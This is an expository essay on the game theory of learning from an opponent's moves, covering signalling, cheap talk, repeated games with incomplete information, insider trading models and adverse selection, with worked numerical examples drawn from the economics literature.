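# What a more capable adversary's moves reveal about what it knows

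## How does a move become evidence about what the mover knows?

Inference from an opponent's moves means treating what another player does (an attack, an offer, a threat, a refusal) as evidence about what that player privately knows. Poker players do this with bets, buyers with asking prices and governments with troop movements. Game theorists study it in games with incomplete information, in which at least one side starts out knowing something the other does not. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published one of the founding models, which describes how employers interpret diplomas, and biologists soon applied similar reasoning to antlers and plumage.

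Most of this theory gives one side more information but otherwise treats the two as equals, who each understand the game and how the other will play it. Real opponents can also differ in how well they model each other and their situation. This difference is the capability gap, and the side that models the other better is the more capable player. A novice holding four aces knows something the professional across the table does not, but the professional is still more capable. The problem is whether the less capable player can learn anything trustworthy from the other's moves, or whether it will mostly draw the conclusions its opponent has prepared for it.

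### Bayes' rule and the assumed strategy

Suppose a defender has posted a hidden guard at a site and wants to know whether an adversary has found out. The adversary either knows about the guard or does not. Game theorists call these two possible versions of the adversary "types", and they define a type by what it knows and what it wants. Before seeing anything, the defender gives each type a probability of 50 percent, which is the defender's prior.

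The prior alone does not let the defender learn from a move. It also needs an assumed strategy, a belief about how likely each type is to make each move. Suppose it thinks that an adversary who knows about the guard stays away with probability 0.9, and that one who does not know stays away with probability 0.3, simply because it has other things to do. The adversary stays away. Out of 200 such situations, the adversary would know in 100 and stay away in 90 of those; in the other 100 it would not know and would stay away in 30. So 90 of the 120 absences come from an adversary who knows. Bayes' rule is this calculation written with probabilities:

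$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{avoids}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

The result, 75 percent, is the posterior. If the adversary had turned up instead, the same calculation would have lowered the belief to 12.5 percent. Only the ratio of the two assumed probabilities matters. Here it is three to one, which turns even odds into odds of three to one. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03 would also have given 75 percent.

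With the same prior and the same move, the posterior still depends on the strategy the defender assumes. If both types stay away equally often, the posterior is 50 percent and the defender has learned nothing. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that an adversary who knows about the guard stays away with probability 0.3 and one who does not with probability 0.9, the posterior falls to 25 percent. This reversal is plausible, because an adversary who has found out about the guard may keep up its innocent-looking visits to hide what it knows, while one who suspects nothing and plans a raid next month may prefer not to be seen near the place.

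The defender may also be unable to notice its error. The adversary stays away in 120 of 200 cases under both the original strategy and the reversed one. A defender who counts absences therefore finds the 60 percent it expected, and keeps concluding 75 percent when the correct figure is 25 percent. To catch the mistake, it would have to learn afterwards what the adversary had known in each case.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern trace a family of such errors to people updating on what they saw without accounting for the protocol, the rule by which the informed party decided what to show them. That rule is part of the evidence, but a more capable adversary chooses its own and may have a good idea of which rule the defender assumes.

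### The signalling game

In standard theory the numbers 0.9 and 0.3 come from a solved game. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, give the usual form. A sender learns its type $t$, drawn from a prior $p$ that both players know, and picks a signal $s$, which can be any observable move. A receiver sees the signal but not the type, and picks an action. What each player gets may depend on the type, the signal and the action together. If $\sigma(t,s)$ is the probability that type $t$ sends signal $s$, the receiver's posterior is

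$$\mu(t;s) = \frac{\sigma(t,s)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'} \sigma(t',s)\,p(t')}$$

In equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, and the $\sigma$ in this formula is the strategy the sender actually uses. The receiver is therefore correct by definition about the sender's strategy. This is a reasonable idealisation for two evenly matched players with long experience of each other, but when the sender is more capable, it assumes away the difficulty that the receiver may be wrong about the sender's strategy.

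How much a receiver can learn depends on how far the types' behaviour differs. In separating play each type makes a different move, and the move gives the type away. In pooling play all types make the same move, and the posterior equals the prior. Everything in between is partly revealing: the types' moves overlap in probability, as in the site example, and the receiver's belief shifts without becoming certain. (Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, uses the term semi-separating, and points out that Bayes' rule does not fix the receiver's belief after a move that no type was expected to make.)

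An opponent who gains by being misread is unlikely to make moves that fully reveal what it knows. *A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) analyses this problem in "intimidation games". In one example, a plaintiff knows whether its case is strong or weak and decides how much to spend on lawyers and evidence. The defendant sees the spending and either settles or fights. A plaintiff with a weak case wants a settlement, while one with a strong case is happy to go to court. The paper finds only two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both types of plaintiff behave alike and the defendant settles. In the other, the plaintiff's behaviour partly reveals the strength of its case. Full revelation fails because, if the defendant settled only with strong plaintiffs, every weak one would have a reason to imitate them.

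### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a move can separate types despite the temptation to imitate. In the model, an employer cannot observe an applicant's productivity. Half the applicants, say, are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. Education adds nothing to productivity in the example, but it is harder for the less productive applicants: $y$ units of education cost them $y$ and cost the more productive applicants only $y/2$.

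Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays accordingly. A less productive applicant who gets 1.5 units earns 2 and spends 1.5, keeping 0.5, but would keep 1 with no education. A more productive applicant spends only 0.75 on the same education and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would keep without it. So only the more productive get the education, and the employer's belief proves correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 also separates the two groups. Below 1, the less productive would gain by getting the education too, and above 2, nobody would get it.

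This is a costly signal, a move that informs because it costs some types more than others. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice whatever wages the employer offered, so the choice would not reveal who was more productive. Even a difference in cost may not be enough. Spence imagines a case where education is available only in amounts of one or three units. Three units cost too much even for the more productive group, and one unit costs so little that the less productive group would get it too, so education fails to distinguish them.

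The same model also has equilibria in which the diploma is worthless as evidence. In one, the employer believes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is certainly worth 1, and that people with 0.4 or more are worth 1.5, the average for all applicants. After the cost of getting 0.4 units, less productive applicants keep 1.1 and more productive ones keep 1.3. Both do better than the 1 they would get with less education, so everybody gets the 0.4 units and the employer learns nothing from it. Experience doesn't correct the employer's low opinion of people with less education, because there are none to hire. With the same applicant costs and abilities, education can therefore reveal productivity fully or not at all, depending on what the employer believes.

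Spence also explains how an employer could come to hold correct beliefs. The employer hires people, later finds out how productive they are, revises its view of what education indicates, and hires again, until new results are consistent with that view. There are many applicants, and each enters the job market too rarely to build a reputation, so none has a reason to manipulate what the employer learns. A player facing one adversary, perhaps only once, has no such series of cases to check its beliefs against. If the contest does repeat, the adversary can take into account what the player will learn from each move.

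### Cheap talk

Many moves are free to make, including cheap talk, which consists of messages that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still inform a sensible receiver when there is a moderate conflict of interest, though the messages must be vague.

Suppose a scout knows the enemy's strength, a number between 0 and 1, and reports to a commander who wants to commit forces that match it. The scout wants the commitment to exceed that strength by a small amount $b$, the bias. If the commander took exact reports at face value, the scout would add $b$ to every one, and the commander would have to stop believing them. But the scout can truthfully report a range. A scout who would be tempted to turn 0.20 into 0.30 may still prefer an honest "low" to "high", because "high" would lead the commander to commit far more than even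 the scout wants.

The theorem says that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. (The original proof contained errors; Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired it and confirmed the result.) For a case with all values equally likely and losses that grow with the square of the error, Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the intervals from a single condition: a scout whose number lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. That condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$:

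$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

Since the lengths must add up to 1, the bias limits the number of intervals. With $b = 0.01$, the scout's reports can distinguish at most seven levels of strength. With $b = 0.05$ they can distinguish at most three, and with $b = 0.1$ only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Once $b$ reaches 0.25, no report carries any information. For any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the scout's reports are unrelated to the true strength and the commander ignores them.

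In the extreme case, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium then gives both players what babbling would give them, so the adversary's words are worthless to the receiver. But few adversaries are completely opposed, and the value of their words depends on whether the conflict covers the particular question the receiver needs answered. Wolitzky retells an example in which a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale, whatever the goods are worth. The buyer can still learn from the seller which good is better, because they have no conflict over that question, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds.

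Lying commonly carries some deterrent, such as the risk of an audit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds that senders then inflate almost everything they say, but this does not systematically fool the receiver, who expects inflation and discounts for it. A sender who told the plain truth would be worse off, since the receiver would discount that too. However, the receiver must know how much senders typically inflate. One who discounts by 10 percent when the sender is inflating by 30 percent makes the same mistake as the defender who assumed the wrong strategy.

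### Three advantages an adversary may have

In all these models, the sender's only advantage is that it knows more than the receiver. This is why the receiver draws inferences from the sender's moves, and it does not by itself undermine those inferences, because a receiver who is right about the sender's strategy can use Bayes' rule however much the sender knows.

An adversary may also reason more deeply about its opponent, meaning that it can model more layers of "what they think I think". A defender who reads absence as a sign of knowledge has modelled the adversary's response to the guard. An adversary who foresees that reading, and takes it into account when deciding whether to stay away or turn up, has gone one layer further. It can then make the defender's probabilities in Bayes' rule, the 0.9 and the 0.3, wrong in the direction it chooses.

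Finally, the adversary may have options the observer doesn't know about. In Kreps and Sobel's game, the set of possible signals is given and both players know it. But a defender who sorts all behaviour into "visits" and "stays away" will record a tunnelling crew as "stays away", along with adversaries who have lost interest. An observer can also be wrong about how hard a move is. Spence's employer will misjudge applicants who have found an easy way to get a diploma that the employer thinks is hard to get. Adjusting the probabilities of the listed moves can't correct these mistakes, because the list itself is wrong.

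An adversary may reason more deeply than the defender, have options the defender doesn't know about, or have more information. Only the first two are part of the capability gap. An adversary may have all three advantages at once, and the defender can't tell from a record of lost encounters which one caused the losses. Telling the defender the adversary's secret would remove the information advantage in that encounter, but the adversary would still have the other two in the next one.

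### Sound and exploitable inference

A defender who doubts its assumption about the adversary's strategy still has to form some belief after seeing a move. A sound inference is an update that is correct on average under every adversary strategy the defender has not ruled out. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) defines the closest formal concept, which it calls safety. Predictions are safe if, under every probability distribution not ruled out, they are on average as good as the predictor expects, even if the predictor's own distribution is false.

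A defender who can't rule out any strategy can't tell from an absence how likely the adversary is to know about the guard. If only an adversary who knows about the guard ever stays away, the probability is 100 percent, and if only an ignorant one does, it is zero. Every figure in between fits some strategy, and the same is true after a visit. Statisticians call this dilation, meaning that the evidence has widened the range of probabilities the defender might assign. In such cases, Grünwald recommends ignoring the observation and keeping the prior. A defender who stays at 50 percent will do as well on average as it expects to, whatever the adversary's strategy, provided that the stakes are the same after either move. This is no longer guaranteed if the defender has more to lose after an absence than after a visit, and an adversary who chooses the moves may be able to make the stakes unequal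 in this way.

An observer can draw a stronger conclusion by ruling out some of the adversary's possible strategies. Suppose a defender starts with even odds that an adversary knows about a guard, and the adversary then stays away. If the defender is sure only that knowing about the guard never makes an adversary less likely to stay away, it can soundly conclude that the probability that the adversary knows is at least 50 percent. If it is sure that knowing makes staying away between 1.5 and 6 times as likely, it can conclude that the probability is between 60 and 86 percent. A capability gap makes it harder to justify ruling strategies out.

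*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) offers a different sort of guarantee, which limits the damage instead of securing the average. In its opening example, someone who has seen the throw of a fair die must truthfully announce either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", and announces the first. A throw of 3 or 4 would have left the announcer a choice. If a coin toss settles that choice, the probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, not the intuitive 1/4 for each number. These figures are also the best cautious answer, on a standard logarithmic score, for a listener who has no idea how the announcer chooses. Under either announcement, the listener will have given 1/6 to a true 3 or 4 and 1/3 to any other true number, so the announcer's choice cannot make the listener's average score worse. Van Ommen and colleagues concede that few real senders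 try to be as uninformative as possible, and that against the others such caution can look excessive.

An exploitable inference is an update rule that an adversary can trigger for its own gain if it knows the rule. Suppose the defender moves the guard to another site whenever its belief that the adversary knows about the guard rises above 60 percent. An adversary who has worked this out and wants the guard gone only has to stay away for a while, whether or not it knows about this particular guard. The defender's belief rises to 75 percent and the guard leaves. Since such an adversary stays away in either case, its absence was no evidence of what it knew, and the defender's belief should have stayed at 50 percent.

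An adversary can exploit an observer's unsound inference only if it knows the observer's rule, can make the move that triggers it, and gains from the observer's response. If a defender has the wrong numbers but would keep its guard in the same place whatever it believed, nobody can exploit the error. An observer that can't be exploited may still be poorly informed. For example, a defender could assume from the start that every adversary stays away equally often, regardless of what the adversary knows. An absence would then never lead the defender to move its guard, but the defender would also learn nothing from an adversary who stayed away for fear of being caught.

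## How much does a well-informed player give away by using what it knows?

An adversary that meets the same player again and again has to consider what each move will teach that player. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out a theory of this problem between 1966 and 1968, in technical reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) recount in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*

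Their game has two players with exactly opposed interests, who play the same matrix game round after round. The matrix is chosen at random at the start, and only the informed player learns which it is. The other player, the observer, knows the possible matrices and the probability of each. In every round the informed player picks a row while the observer picks a column, and the observer pays the informed player the number where they cross. Both see the row and the column, but the observer doesn't see the payments until the game is over, so it can learn about the matrix only from the informed player's moves.

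The two players are equally capable here and differ only in information. To profit from its knowledge, the informed player has to behave differently in different matrices, and this lets the observer work out the matrix.

### Three small games

Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through three examples, each with two equally likely matrices, $a$ and $b$. In one of them, which can go by the name of the open game, secrecy is pointless:

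$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The informed player plays the top row in $a$ and the bottom row in $b$. After one round the observer knows the matrix, but this doesn't help it, because every entry in the row it faces is 0. The informed player gets 0 a round, the most that either matrix offers. If it hid its knowledge by choosing rows the same way in both matrices, it would in effect be playing the average of the two and lose 1/4 a round.

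Changing the entries produces a secrecy game:

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Playing top in $a$ and bottom in $b$ is again the obvious choice, and it earns the informed player 1/2 on average in the first round. But the observer then knows the matrix and plays the right column in $a$ or the left column in $b$ from then on, so the informed player averages only half a point in total over 100 rounds. It does much better by ignoring what it knows and tossing a coin between the rows in every round. That earns an average of 1/4 a round, or 25 points over 100 rounds, and no strategy earns more in the long run.

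The remaining example is a hint game, with three columns:

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

An observer who knows the matrix loses nothing, because it can play the middle column in $a$ and the left column in $b$. An observer who has learned nothing can play the right column, where gains and losses of 2 cancel out. The informed player therefore gets 0 whether it reveals everything or nothing.

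The informed player can earn 1 a round by partly revealing what it knows. At the start it chooses a row at random, playing top with probability 3/4 in $a$ and 1/4 in $b$, and it keeps to that row for the rest of the game. An observer who sees the top row assigns $a$ a posterior probability of 3/4. Against that row, the observer then loses an average of 3 by playing the left column and 1 by playing either the middle or the right. The right column would average zero if the observer still thought $a$ and $b$ equally likely, and the middle column would lose nothing if the observer were certain of $a$. The bottom row has the mirror-image effect, with a posterior of 1/4 for $a$.

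### Choosing what the observer will believe

The informed player can pick the posteriors first and derive its strategy from them. Suppose it wants the observer to reach posterior $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, for each of several signals $s$. Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma guarantees that it can do this whenever the posteriors average back to the prior, $p=\sum_s\lambda_s p_s$. In matrix $k$ it should send signal $s$ with probability

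$$x(s\mid k)=\frac{\lambda_s\,p_s(k)}{p(k)}$$

In the hint game, the prior on $a$ is 1/2 and the posterior of 3/4 for $a$ should arise half the time, so the formula gives the probability of playing top in $a$ as $(1/2\times 3/4)/(1/2)=3/4$. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, derives the lemma in one line by solving Bayes' rule for the strategy instead of the posterior.

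The only limit on the informed player's choice is that the observer's possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior belief. Bayes' rule imposes this limit in every round. For example, the defender of the guarded site started at 50 percent, then reached 75 percent in 60 percent of cases and 12.5 percent in the other 40 percent, which averages to 50. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next belief is the current belief. An adversary can make the observer's belief rise or fall in a given round, but can't change it on average unless the observer is wrong about the adversary's strategy, as the defender was about an adversary who always stayed away.

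### The concavification theorem

Let $u(p)$ be what the informed player earns per round if the observer gives matrix $a$ probability $p$ and the informed player reveals nothing further. This is the value of the average matrix at $p$. For the three games it is

$$u_{\text{open}}=-p(1-p),\qquad u_{\text{secrecy}}=p(1-p),\qquad u_{\text{hint}}=\min\{4p,\;4(1-p),\;|4p-2|\}$$

The informed player can split the observer's belief, replacing the value at the prior with a weighted average of the values at other beliefs. On a graph of $u$, this average lies on a straight line joining two points of the curve. The highest values the player can reach, whether on such a line or on the curve itself, form the concavification of $u$, written $\operatorname{cav}u$. It is the lowest concave curve that never falls below $u$, shaped like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Aumann and Maschler proved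 that the long-run value of the game is $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$.

In the open game, $u$ sags between its two ends and the string runs straight across at 0, so the informed player should reveal everything. In the secrecy game, $u$ is already an arch and the string lies along it. Even a hint would cost the informed player something there: moving the observer to 3/4 or 1/4 would lower its earnings from 1/4 to 3/16. In the hint game, $u$ has peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and drops to 0 between them, so the string runs from peak to peak. (Bayesian persuasion, a later theory of senders who commit in advance to what they will disclose, uses the same geometry.)

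The informed player can't beat this value for long, because what it uses in a round it also gives away. Renault proves this as an exact equality. The expected change in the observer's belief in a round equals the expected distance between the probabilities with which the informed player chooses its rows in the true matrix and the probabilities the observer expects before it sees the row. And the belief can't go on changing by much, since it has to stay between 0 and 1. For each matrix, the expected squares of all the changes add up to at most $p_k(1-p_k)$, however long the game lasts. Over $T$ rounds the average change is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives a bound on the value $v_T$ of the game with $T$ rounds:

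$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)\;\le\;v_T(p)\;\le\;\operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{M\sum_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in the matrices. In the secrecy game, $M$ and the sum are both 1, so the informed player can average at most 0.35 a round over 100 rounds and at most 0.26 over 10,000.

Jacquemet and Koessler had people play all three kinds of game in the laboratory, for one to five rounds. Informed subjects used their knowledge very accurately when it was worth using, but couldn't hide it completely when they should have. Being informed still never left them worse off, and their advantage shrank as the games got longer. The working paper reports that the measured value of information agreed with the theory in most cases, while the journal version of *Using or Hiding Private Information?* claims only that the qualitative pattern held. An observer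 who learned to read opponents by playing against people like these would probably overestimate how much a more capable opponent gives away.

### An observer who doesn't know the strategy

In Renault's proof of the upper bound, the observer computes its posterior after every round and plays the best column for that posterior. Renault points out that the observer can do this only if it knows the informed player's strategy. A real observer may have to guess the strategy, and in the secrecy game it loses a lot if it guesses badly.

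Suppose the observer takes the first move as truthful, reading top as $a$ and bottom as $b$, and never revises that conclusion. An informed player that knows this opens with the opposite move. In $a$ it plays bottom and gives up its first payment. The observer concludes that the matrix is $b$ and settles on the left column, where it would pay nothing if the matrix were $b$. The informed player then plays top for the rest of the game and earns 1 in every round, the highest payment in the matrix and four times the value of 1/4.

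The observer cannot fix this just by revising its guess after each move. If it always trusts the latest move, it will play left after bottom and right after top. In $a$, the informed player can then alternate between bottom and top and collect 1 every other round, an average of 1/2. The observer does no better if it ignores the moves and plays left with some fixed probability $y$, because the informed player can then earn an average of $y$ a round in $a$ and $1-y$ in $b$, which is 1/2 averaged across the two games. To hold its average loss to 1/4, the observer must respond to the informed player's moves without trusting any one interpretation of them.

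### Blackwell's approachability

Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) provides a method for doing this. Blackwell considered games in which each round produces several payoffs at once, and asked when a player can force their long-run averages into a target region. If the region is convex, a player can do so if it has a suitable reply to every mixture of moves its opponent might use, even without knowing which mixture the opponent is using. According to Renault, Elon Kohlberg later showed that this method gives the observer an optimal strategy in Aumann and Maschler's game.

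The observer first sets a target payment $\xi_k$ for each matrix. To find the targets, it draws the tangent to $\operatorname{cav}u$ at the prior and reads its height at the two ends of the graph. In the secrecy game, the tangent at $p=1/2$ is flat, so both targets are 1/4.

From then on the observer keeps one account per matrix. The account for $a$ records what it would have paid per round so far if $a$ were the true matrix, and the account for $b$ does the same for $b$. It can calculate both, because it knows the matrices and has seen every move. In Tomala's version of the strategy, the observer then gives each matrix a weight in proportion to how far its account $v_k$ exceeds the target, with zero weight for any account that is on or below target:

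$$q_k=\frac{(v_k-\xi_k)^+}{\sum_j (v_j-\xi_j)^+}$$

In the next round, it plays as it would in the matrix averaged with these weights. If no account is over target, it may make any move.

Suppose that in the first 100 rounds of the secrecy game, the players have chosen top and left together 30 times and bottom and right together 27 times. The accounts are 0.30 and 0.27, which exceed the targets by 0.05 and 0.02, so the weights are 5/7 and 2/7. The uninformed player's best reply in the average matrix is to play left with probability 2/7 and right with probability 5/7. Whichever row the informed player chooses, the weighted payment then averages 10/49, or about 0.20, which is below 0.25, so the excess tends to shrink. The same happens at any other weights, because the tangent lies on or above $u$ everywhere. The expected overshoot falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and in the secrecy game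 it is at most 0.02 a round after 10,000 rounds.

A weight of 5/7 on $a$ means only that the observer's losses would have exceeded the target most if $a$ were true. It is not the probability that $a$ is true, although the weights look like a posterior. The informed player can move the weights as it likes, but this can't raise its long-run payoff above the targets, even if it knows the observer's whole method, provided it can't predict the observer's random draws.

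The guarantee therefore holds against an adversary who reasons more deeply, but it fails if the adversary has moves that the observer has left out of the matrices or can't see, because the accounts would then be wrong. The method can also lose more than necessary against a poor opponent. If the informed player naively plays top in $a$ and bottom in $b$, an observer who knows this loses nothing after the first round, while one who only keeps its accounts on target may go on losing as much as 1/4 a round.

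### Games without a running score

This accounting works because the observer's overall loss is the average of its losses in separate rounds. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) studies other long-run payoffs, which can depend on the whole course of play in almost any way, as long as changing finitely many rounds makes no difference. An investor who cares about how much profits fluctuate has a payoff of this kind.

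As in the older theory, the informed player's maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the observer does, is the concavification of $u$. It can secure this amount by revealing information only once, at the start. But the observer may no longer be able to prevent the informed player from getting more.

In the paper's example, the players take turns choosing left or right, and two states, $a$ and $b$, are equally likely. If the observer chooses left infinitely often, the informed player gets −1 in $a$ and 2 in $b$. If only the informed player does so, it gets −2 in $a$ and 1 in $b$. If neither does, it gets 0. The informed player can guarantee an average of 1/4 over the two states, or nearly 1/2 if it knows the observer's strategy. To get nearly 1/2, it chooses right until it is almost certain whether the observer will keep choosing left. If the observer will, the informed player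 keeps choosing right and averages 1/2. If not, it switches to left in $b$ only, which earns 1 in $b$ and 0 in $a$ and so also averages 1/2.

An observer who knows the informed player's strategy can hold that player to about 1/4 by tracking its own posterior and changing its play whenever the posterior has moved far enough. Castellon Koltun and colleagues stress that this defence requires knowing the strategy, and that there may be no single defence that works against every opponent. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the result depends on which player can predict the other, so a difference in capability can decide it. The gap between these values doesn't depend on counting to infinity, since it also appears in a variant where left has to make up more than a tenth of a player's moves.

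Small errors about the weight players give to early and late rounds are less dangerous. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) considers games in which moves also change the state of play and later rounds count no more than earlier ones. A uniform value is one that both sides can approximately guarantee in every sufficiently long game. If such a game has a uniform value, each player has a strategy that stays close to optimal when the weights are slightly wrong. Aumann and Maschler's game also has a uniform value.

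### Hiding among random trades

The observer in these games sees the informed player's exact actions, but a dealer in a financial market may see only a total that mixes informed orders with orders from people trading for unrelated reasons. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, analysed how an insider exploits this. In the one-period version, a share has true value $v$, which is normally distributed with mean $p_0$ and variance $\Sigma_0$. An insider knows $v$ and orders $x$ shares, where a negative number is a sale. Noise traders order a random amount $u$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_u^2$. Competing market makers see only the total, $y=x+u$, and trade at a price equal to their expectation of $v$ given $y$.

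Suppose they use a linear rule, $p=p_0+\lambda y$. The insider then expects a profit of $(v-p_0-\lambda x)\,x$, because the noise averages out. The order that maximises this is

$$x=\beta(v-p_0),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

The insider holds back because every extra share it buys raises the price of all of them. Market makers who expect this strategy should set $\lambda$ by regressing the value on the total order:

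$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\Sigma_0}{\beta^2\Sigma_0+\sigma_u^2}$$

Putting $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ into this equation gives $\beta^2\Sigma_0=\sigma_u^2$. The insider's order therefore varies exactly as much as the noise does. It follows that

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}{2\sigma_u},\qquad \operatorname{var}(v\mid y)=\Sigma_0-\frac{(\beta\Sigma_0)^2}{2\sigma_u^2}=\frac{\Sigma_0}{2}$$

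Trading halves the market makers' uncertainty, as measured by the variance, however much noise there is. If the noise doubles, the insider doubles its order and its profit, and the price is as informative as before. When Kyle lets trading run continuously over a day, the insider releases its information gradually, and by the end the price reflects all of it.

For example, suppose the share's value has a standard deviation of \$10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth \$8 more than expected buys 800 shares, which raises the price by \$4 and earns a profit of \$3,200 on average. Averaged over all possible values, the insider makes \$5,000, the noise traders lose \$5,000 and the market makers break even.

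The market makers break even only because they are right about the insider's strategy, which Kyle notes they assume without observing. Suppose they react half as strongly as they should, raising the price by \$2.50 for every 1,000 shares instead of \$5. The insider doubles its orders and makes \$10,000 on average. The noise traders now lose only \$2,500, and the market makers lose the other \$7,500.

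The simple form of the insider's strategy also depends on the distributions being normal. Kühn and Lorenz (2023), in *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games*, allow any distributions with finitely many values. They prove that an equilibrium always exists if the insider can choose its orders partly at random, but may not exist otherwise.

### Pricing the inference in advance

Glosten and Milgrom (1985) gave the dealer a different way to protect itself in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. Customers arrive one at a time and may buy or sell a single share, so the size of an order can't reveal or disguise anything. Before each customer arrives, the dealer quotes an ask price at which it will sell and a bid price at which it will buy. Competition makes it set the ask at what it would think the share was worth after seeing the customer buy, and the bid at what it would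 think after seeing the customer sell. The dealer doesn't regret the trade afterwards, because the price already accounts for what the trade reveals.

In their example, a share is worth either 1 or 11. Suppose the two values are equally likely and 20 percent of customers are insiders who know the value. The rest are noise traders, who buy or sell with equal probability for reasons of their own. A customer then buys with probability 0.6 if the share is worth 11 and 0.4 if it is worth 1. After a purchase, the dealer should therefore think the high value is 60 percent likely, which makes the share worth 7 on average. By the same reasoning, it is worth 5 on average after a sale. The dealer buys at 5 and sells at 7, and the spread of 2 comes entirely from what the dealer would infer from the trade. The noise traders again pay for the insiders' profits, but in this model they do so through the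 spread.

Kyle's insider chooses how much to give away by choosing the size of its order. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, the insiders simply buy when the share is worth more than the ask and sell when it is worth less than the bid, and the market learns from the imbalance between purchases and sales. When insiders are rare, doubling their share of the customers roughly doubles the spread but cuts the number of trades needed to reveal the value by about three quarters. The dealer has to know how common insiders are, because if it assumes 10 percent of customers are insiders when 20 percent are, it sells shares for 6.50 that are worth 7 on average.

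When the other customers can refuse a bad price, a high ask drives them away and leaves the dealer facing mostly insiders. Suppose insiders make up 30 percent of customers and the high value has a 10 percent probability. If the others' maximum prices are spread evenly between zero and twice the expected value, the dealer loses money at every ask price that could attract them, so it stops selling to them. In other versions of the model, the dealer stops both buying and selling. It then has no trades to learn from, and the market stays shut until the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way.

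## What does an offer or an acceptance reveal about the thing being traded?

A dealer who faces too many insiders may have to stop trading, and a market for used cars can shut down for much the same reason. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, assumed that owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality $x$ is worth $x$ to its owner and $1.5x$ to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer. A lower price doesn't help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market. At any price $p$ up to 2, the cars for sale are worth only $3p/4$ to a buyer on average, so nobody buys one.

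Economists call it adverse selection when the terms of a deal attract the people the other side least wants to deal with. In medical insurance, the customer knows more than the insurer. When an insurer raises its premium, healthy people drop out, and Akerlof suggested that this was why Americans over 65 had trouble getting insurance at any price. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65.

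### Acquiring a company

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, turned Akerlof's market into a problem for a single bidder. A company is worth between 0 and 100 dollars a share to its present owner, with every value equally likely. Only the owner knows this value, but both know the company would be worth 50 percent more under the bidder's management. The bidder makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the company is worth to the owner.

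Most people reason that the company is worth 50 on average to the owner and 75 to the bidder, so that a bid of 60 should leave both with a profit. But the owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less. A company that the bidder gets for 60 is therefore worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the bidder, who loses 15. The owner accepts a bid of $b$ with probability $b/100$, so the expected loss from making it is

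$$\frac{b}{100}\left(b-\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{b}{2}\right)=\frac{b^2}{400}$$

That comes to 9 for a bid of 60. Every positive bid loses money on average, and the bidder does best to bid nothing.

This bidder knows from the instructions which bids the owner will accept, whereas the defender of the guarded site had to guess how its adversary behaved. The bidder only has to work out, before bidding, what an acceptance would imply.

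Very few people do. Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse* that Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people with no money at stake and to 66 who could win or lose money. In both groups, over 90 percent bid more than zero, and most bid between 50 and 75. In another study Thaler describes, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and learned the company's true value after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly towards the end. The feedback is confusing, though, because a bid of 60 loses money 40 percent of the time, makes money 20 percent of the time and otherwise has no effect.

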